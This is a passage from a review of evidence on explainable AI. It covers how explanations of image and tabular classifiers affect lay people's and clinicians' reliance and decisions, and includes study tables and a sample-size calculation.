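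Discovering features matters more than checking for listed ones, because no list will include a feature that nobody suspected. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a pneumonia detector that relied on markings specific to each hospital's X-rays, and cancer detectors that relied on the way a laboratory stained its samples. Delzer and Bender also tested SpRAy, which sorts a model's heatmaps into clusters so that unusual strategies stand out. It performed poorly when the features were complex or when very few training cases broke the misleading pattern, so people still have to recognise some of these features themselves.

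A test of discovery should give no hint that anything is wrong. Researchers could train several models, plant a different feature in each and leave some models without one, so that always reporting a problem would earn participants no credit. They would ask an open question about what the model relied on before offering any list of possible answers. The study could use the four conditions proposed earlier for a study of clinicians. All participants would have the same number of chances to test their ideas on the model. The researchers would record answers before those tests to see what the explanation had suggested, and again afterward to see whether people could correct it.

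Asking users whether the model is fit for use would not be an adequate substitute for asking them to detect the planted feature, because people in pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues approved a model even when they knew it was biased. Cost does not rule out a better test with members of the public, since Sixt and colleagues estimate that comparing one explanation with their plain pictures would cost about £1,400.

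## Clinicians and other users deciding with a model's help

Boxes on matching parts of training photographs made people slightly better at judging a bird classifier's labels. Researchers have not found a similar gain when people use training examples with highlighted features to make their own decisions. The largest test with non-experts found no benefit over examples alone, and the only test with clinicians was too small to rule out a substantial benefit.

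### Advice about birds

For *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) recruited 274 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk and their university. Each person named the species in 12 bird photographs, with a reference picture of every species. After each answer, they saw a model's suggestion and could change their mind. The suggestion was right for seven of the 12 photographs.

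The researchers randomly assigned people to see the suggestion alone or with one of three explanations. One highlighted pixels in the new photograph with SHAP. Another showed, without labels, the two training photographs that the network encoded most similarly to the new one. The combined explanation showed those two photographs with SHAP highlights.

A right final answer doesn't show that the advice helped, because the person may have known the bird already. Casolin and colleagues therefore used the first answers to calculate two measures of appropriate reliance for each person:

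relative AI reliance = (wrong first answers changed to follow right advice) ÷ (all wrong first answers followed by right advice)

relative self-reliance = (right first answers kept despite wrong advice) ÷ (all right first answers followed by wrong advice)

Good judgment requires high scores on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who always follows the model's advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and the scores are reversed for someone who always ignores it.

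| Explanation | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Highlights | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Examples | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Examples with highlights | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

People who saw examples, with or without highlights, accepted correct advice significantly more often than people who saw only highlights. But they also abandoned their own correct answers significantly more often than people who saw no explanation. Examples seem to have made people more willing to follow the model without helping them tell when it was wrong.

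Adding highlights to the examples didn't measurably help. Accuracy rose by 5.5 percentage points after advice with the combined explanation and by 7.3 after advice with examples alone. If the four groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval for the effect of adding highlights runs from about 6 points worse to 2 points better. This interval is a new calculation from the published averages and standard deviations. Relative self-reliance was also lower with the combined explanation, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

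The measures of reliance are fairly noisy. At these levels of accuracy, each is based on only about three photographs per person, and Casolin and colleagues scored anyone with no relevant cases as 50%. They describe their analysis as exploratory and suggest that the combined explanation may have overloaded people with information. Another possibility is that people learned little from the highlighted pixels, since highlights on individual pixels were almost useless in the earlier study of black borders.

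In a second task, the same people saw explanations for four new photographs and predicted the model's suggestion. Casolin and colleagues called an explanation high-quality if both training photographs showed the species the model suggested. When the suggestion was wrong and the explanation was high-quality, people who saw examples predicted the suggestion correctly about 34 percentage points more often than people who saw only highlights. When the suggestion was right but one of the examples showed another species, they predicted it correctly about 29 points less often than the highlights-only group.

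People could have done this by recognising the species in the examples, and Casolin and colleagues acknowledge that participants didn't need to understand why the model made its suggestion. Each combination of right or wrong advice and high or low quality also had only one photograph, so the differences may partly reflect those particular birds.

### Examples that reveal the model's errors

Examples were more useful when they showed the model's earlier mistakes. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning, to make decisions while thinking aloud. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed someone's profession from a short biography.

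Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with a model's predictions. The model was right about ten of the 16. For eight cases, LIME highlighted the features that had contributed to the prediction. For the other eight, participants saw the two most similar training cases, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each. No condition combined examples with highlights.

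| Model's prediction | Right decisions with highlights | Right decisions with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 114 of 130 | 114 of 130 |
| Wrong | 16 of 78 | 34 of 78 |

We calculated these totals by adding the published counts for both tasks. Users made equally good decisions with either explanation when the model was right, so the whole advantage of examples came from cases where it was wrong. We counted decisions by the same person as separate, and Chen and colleagues advise caution with their p-values because the sample was small.

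On the cases the model got wrong, participants did worse with highlights than they had done alone, but about the same with examples. Nobody saw the model's predictions without an explanation, so the study cannot separate the harm done by highlighting from the harm done by wrong advice. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between examples and highlights.

Chen and colleagues explain the results through users' own intuition, by which they mean the beliefs and rules of thumb that people bring to a decision. They describe three ways in which intuition led participants to reject a prediction:

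- **A strong view of the answer:** one participant ignored a prediction about a truck driver's income because he knew something about pay in that job.
- **A view about the features:** participants looked at the evidence in the explanation and rejected the prediction if they disagreed with it.
- **A sign that the model was unreliable:** participants doubted a prediction if the model had been wrong about similar cases.

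Highlighting seems to have interfered with participants' own judgement. One said that the coloured words in the biographies made them "think less", and another scanned the colours instead of reading the text. Examples left the new case unmarked, so participants could form an opinion before looking at the explanation.

Examples also gave a much clearer sign that the model was unreliable. When the model was wrong about the new case and both similar cases, participants made the right decision 20 times out of 23. In the other cases that the model got wrong, they were right only 14 times out of 55. Errors on both similar cases were a reliable warning in this small set of cases, because the model's new prediction was wrong every time they occurred.

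This probably explains much of the difference from the bird study, in which the examples had no labels and could not reveal the model's past errors. The tasks and participants also differed. It remains unknown whether adding highlights to labelled examples would improve decisions further or make people pay less attention to the labels.

Chen and colleagues' results also show why good decisions are only indirect evidence that users know what a model relied on. Of the three ways of rejecting a prediction, only the one based on features requires any idea of what the model used. A participant who sees that the model misclassified two similar teachers can sensibly reject its next prediction without knowing why it made those mistakes. Knowing the features can lead to worse decisions if the user's beliefs about them are wrong. Several participants rejected correct predictions because they disagreed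 with the weight of a highlighted feature.

### Three studies of physicians

Clinicians usually have stronger views of the right answer than the public does. Researchers have tested training examples and highlighting with clinicians, but only one of the following studies combined the two.

| Study | Clinicians | Comparison | Combination tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folke and colleagues | 8 | A highlighted X-ray, with or without highlighted examples | Yes |
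| *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* | 14 | Similar heartbeats and an input editor against feature importance | No |
| Prinster and colleagues | 220 | Highlighted regions against comparison images | No |

Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, recruited seven radiology residents and a medical student. The study used a network that detects pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Each combined explanation highlighted features in the new X-ray and in four training X-rays chosen by Bayesian teaching. The four examples were one correct and one incorrect prediction of pneumothorax, and one correct and one incorrect prediction of its absence.

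In the first part of Folke and colleagues' study, each participant diagnosed eight X-rays, saw the explanations and predicted the network's diagnoses. On average, participants predicted six of the eight correctly. The researchers accounted for participants' own diagnoses in the analysis, but they had no control condition without explanations.

The highlights also nearly revealed the network's diagnosis. The network estimates the probability of pneumothorax at every pixel and bases its diagnosis on the number of pixels with a high probability. The highlights show those pixel probabilities, so a participant who sees a large bright area can predict "pneumothorax" without studying the examples. The highlights give useful information about the last step of the calculation, but they don't explain why the network gave those pixels a high probability. If the network had learned to associate pneumothorax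 with the tube that doctors use to treat it, the highlights might not make this clear.

In the second part, participants now saw the network's diagnosis and decided whether to certify the network for similar images. They judged eight X-rays with the full explanation and, as a control that the first part lacked, eight with only the highlights on the new X-ray. Half of the network's diagnoses were wrong.

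Participants certified the network in 46 of 64 cases when its diagnosis was right and in 25 of 64 when it was wrong. Adding the examples made no reliable difference, but the comparison was very imprecise because each condition had only 32 right and 32 wrong diagnoses. Even if all the answers were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 30 percentage points either way for the difference between conditions in how well participants told right diagnoses from wrong ones. This is a new calculation from the published totals.

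Folke and colleagues describe the pattern of certification as appropriate trust and credit the explanations with making it possible. But trained radiologists could have produced the same pattern by checking the X-ray themselves and certifying the network when they agreed with it. Most decisions followed participants' agreement with the diagnosis, and the study had no comparison group without explanations. A few comments suggest that some participants also noticed patterns in the network's errors, such as poor results on lungs with previous surgery. Testing whether they were right about these patterns would have been better evidence of understanding.

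*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) tested an interface with 14 physicians. It showed them a model's classification of a heartbeat together with similar heartbeats, and let them edit the heartbeat being classified to see how the classification changed. The physicians were better at relating the model's uncertainty to medically relevant factors with this interface than with one that showed feature importance.

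The editor lets physicians test directly what the model relies on. But the interface added the editor and the similar heartbeats together, so the comparison doesn't show how much either helped. A control group with the similar heartbeats and no editor would have separated their effects.

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) tested highlighted regions against comparison images in a far larger sample. According to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, 220 physicians took part, 132 of them radiologists. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI assistant. Prinster and colleagues conclude that the type of explanation affected physicians' diagnostic performance and trust, even when the physicians were unaware of it.

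This is good evidence that the form of an explanation affects clinicians' decisions. We can conclude little from it about whether explanations help them understand a model, because the assistant was simulated and there was no working network behind its highlights for them to learn about. The physicians were also unaware of the explanations' influence, which is a reason to doubt studies that only ask clinicians whether an explanation influenced them.

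### What clinicians report and how they perform

Clinicians often like explanations that do little to improve their performance. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The table includes only studies that explicitly measured an outcome.

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Studies with a positive result |
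|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Safety when the model is wrong | 6 | 2 (33%) |

Most of the results for understanding, trust and usefulness come from clinicians' own ratings. The figure for diagnostic decisions looks almost as good, but it overstates the benefit of explanations because it includes studies in which the model's advice produced most of the improvement.

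In one of these studies, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans without help, then with a model's prediction, and finally with highlights as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with both. The prediction accounted for 5.2 percentage points of the 6-point rise, though Ud Din and colleagues count the total rise as a positive result. The highlights added only 0.8 points, about seven more correct readings out of 875, and this was not statistically significant. When neurosurgeons changed a decision because of the highlights, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

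Other studies in the review compared clinicians' ratings with their performance more directly. In one, 27 ophthalmologists often rated their understanding higher than it actually was. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations reduced accuracy and did not affect trust. In another study, 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses when they saw a model's predictions with heatmaps during routine work.

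*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a broader review, also found mixed effects. Of the 13 studies of performance it covers, explanations improved results in five, made no difference in six and made them worse in two.

Ud Din and colleagues find the most consistent benefits for what they call example-based methods. These include training examples, but also counterfactual explanations, which change the input until the prediction changes. Their strongest evidence for the category is a study of 118 non-experts, who preferred artificially generated counterfactual images to heatmaps.

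The evidence for real cases is weaker. In one study of 16 clinicians, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% with an approach that showed similar cases. In another study, of six clinicians, prototype-based explanations and scores for medical attributes raised confidence in both right and wrong predictions. The second result is more relevant here because prototype networks combine training examples with highlighted features.

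Recent research still depends heavily on clinicians' ratings. For example, in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) asked 39 nurses and physicians to evaluate three kinds of explanation for a network that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The explanations were importance scores for features, rules sufficient for the prediction, and counterfactuals. None of them showed training cases.

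Every participant saw all three explanations for five realistic but artificial patients. They rated statements about trust and understanding from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Importance scores received the highest average rating for understanding the model (0.74), followed by counterfactuals (0.55) and rules (0.52).

Counterfactuals give the most direct evidence of what a model relied on, but clinicians felt they understood the model better with importance scores. The researchers didn't test what the clinicians had learned about the model.

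As one more objective measure, Brown and colleagues asked participants to rank the five features they thought best indicated the patient's risk, and let them change the ranking after each explanation. Importance scores led to the most changes. But the question was about the patient rather than the model, and the researchers did not score the rankings as right or wrong. All five patients were also realistic high-risk cases, and the model predicted high risk for each, so the study could not test whether clinicians would reject a false alarm.

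Of the 39 participants, 18 wanted to see several kinds of explanation together, and 30 preferred a short list of important features to a full one. A combined explanation may therefore appeal to many clinicians if it is brief, but these preferences don't show that it would improve their decisions.

Few developers of medical systems produce explanations based on prototypes. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 371 studies and found only seven that used approaches based on concepts, prototypes or causes. Most of the 371 used highlighting or other methods that explain a model after training.

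### Few clinicians, many cases

Clinicians are hard to recruit, and the median study in Ud Din and colleagues' review had only ten. Asking each clinician to judge several cases can make a small study much more precise, but the gain is limited.

The earlier calculation of sample size allowed for chance and for differences between clinicians, but the benefit of highlighting may also vary between cases. If every clinician judges every case once with highlighting and once without, the uncertainty in the average benefit is approximately:

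variance of the average benefit = a² ÷ n + b² ÷ k + e² ÷ (n × k)

Here n is the number of clinicians and k is the number of cases. The true benefit has a standard deviation of a between clinicians and b between cases, and e is the random variation in a single comparison. Adding clinicians reduces only the first and third terms, and adding cases reduces only the second and third.

In this invented example, a and b are both 15 percentage points, and e is 68 points, the value for right-or-wrong answers if accuracy rises from 50% to 70%.

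| Clinicians | Cases | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | ±20 points |
| 10 | 40 | ±12 points |
| 100 | 8 | ±12 points |
| 300 | 1 | ±30 points |

Ten clinicians judging 40 cases provide about as much precision as 100 clinicians judging eight. With a single case, the margin of error is large even with 300 clinicians, because the result depends too much on that case. The second task in the bird study had this problem because it used one photograph for each combination of advice and explanation quality.

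Ud Din and colleagues rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. The number of clinicians matters, but a rule that ignores the number of cases can undervalue a small study with many cases and overvalue a large survey with only one case.

Adding cases cannot remove the uncertainty from differences between clinicians. In the example, a study with ten clinicians would still have a margin of about 9 points, however many cases it used. The formula also assumes that the clinicians are a random sample. Six of the eight participants in the pneumothorax study came from the same London hospital group, and more X-rays would not have shown whether radiologists elsewhere would respond the same way.

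The analysis must also allow for some clinicians benefiting more than others. Brown and colleagues gave each participant a separate baseline in their statistical model, so a person who rates everything highly does not distort the comparison. But they do not report letting the preference for one explanation over another vary between people. If it does vary, their comparison is less certain than the published p-values suggest.

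Long sessions may also tire clinicians and give them more chance to carry what they learn about the model into the control condition. Repeating the same cases works only if people don't remember their earlier answers. Chen and colleagues found that participants often failed to recognise repeated incomes and biographies, but a radiologist is more likely to remember an unusual X-ray. Rotating different cases between clinicians, as in the study proposed earlier, avoids this problem but makes the margin of error somewhat wider.
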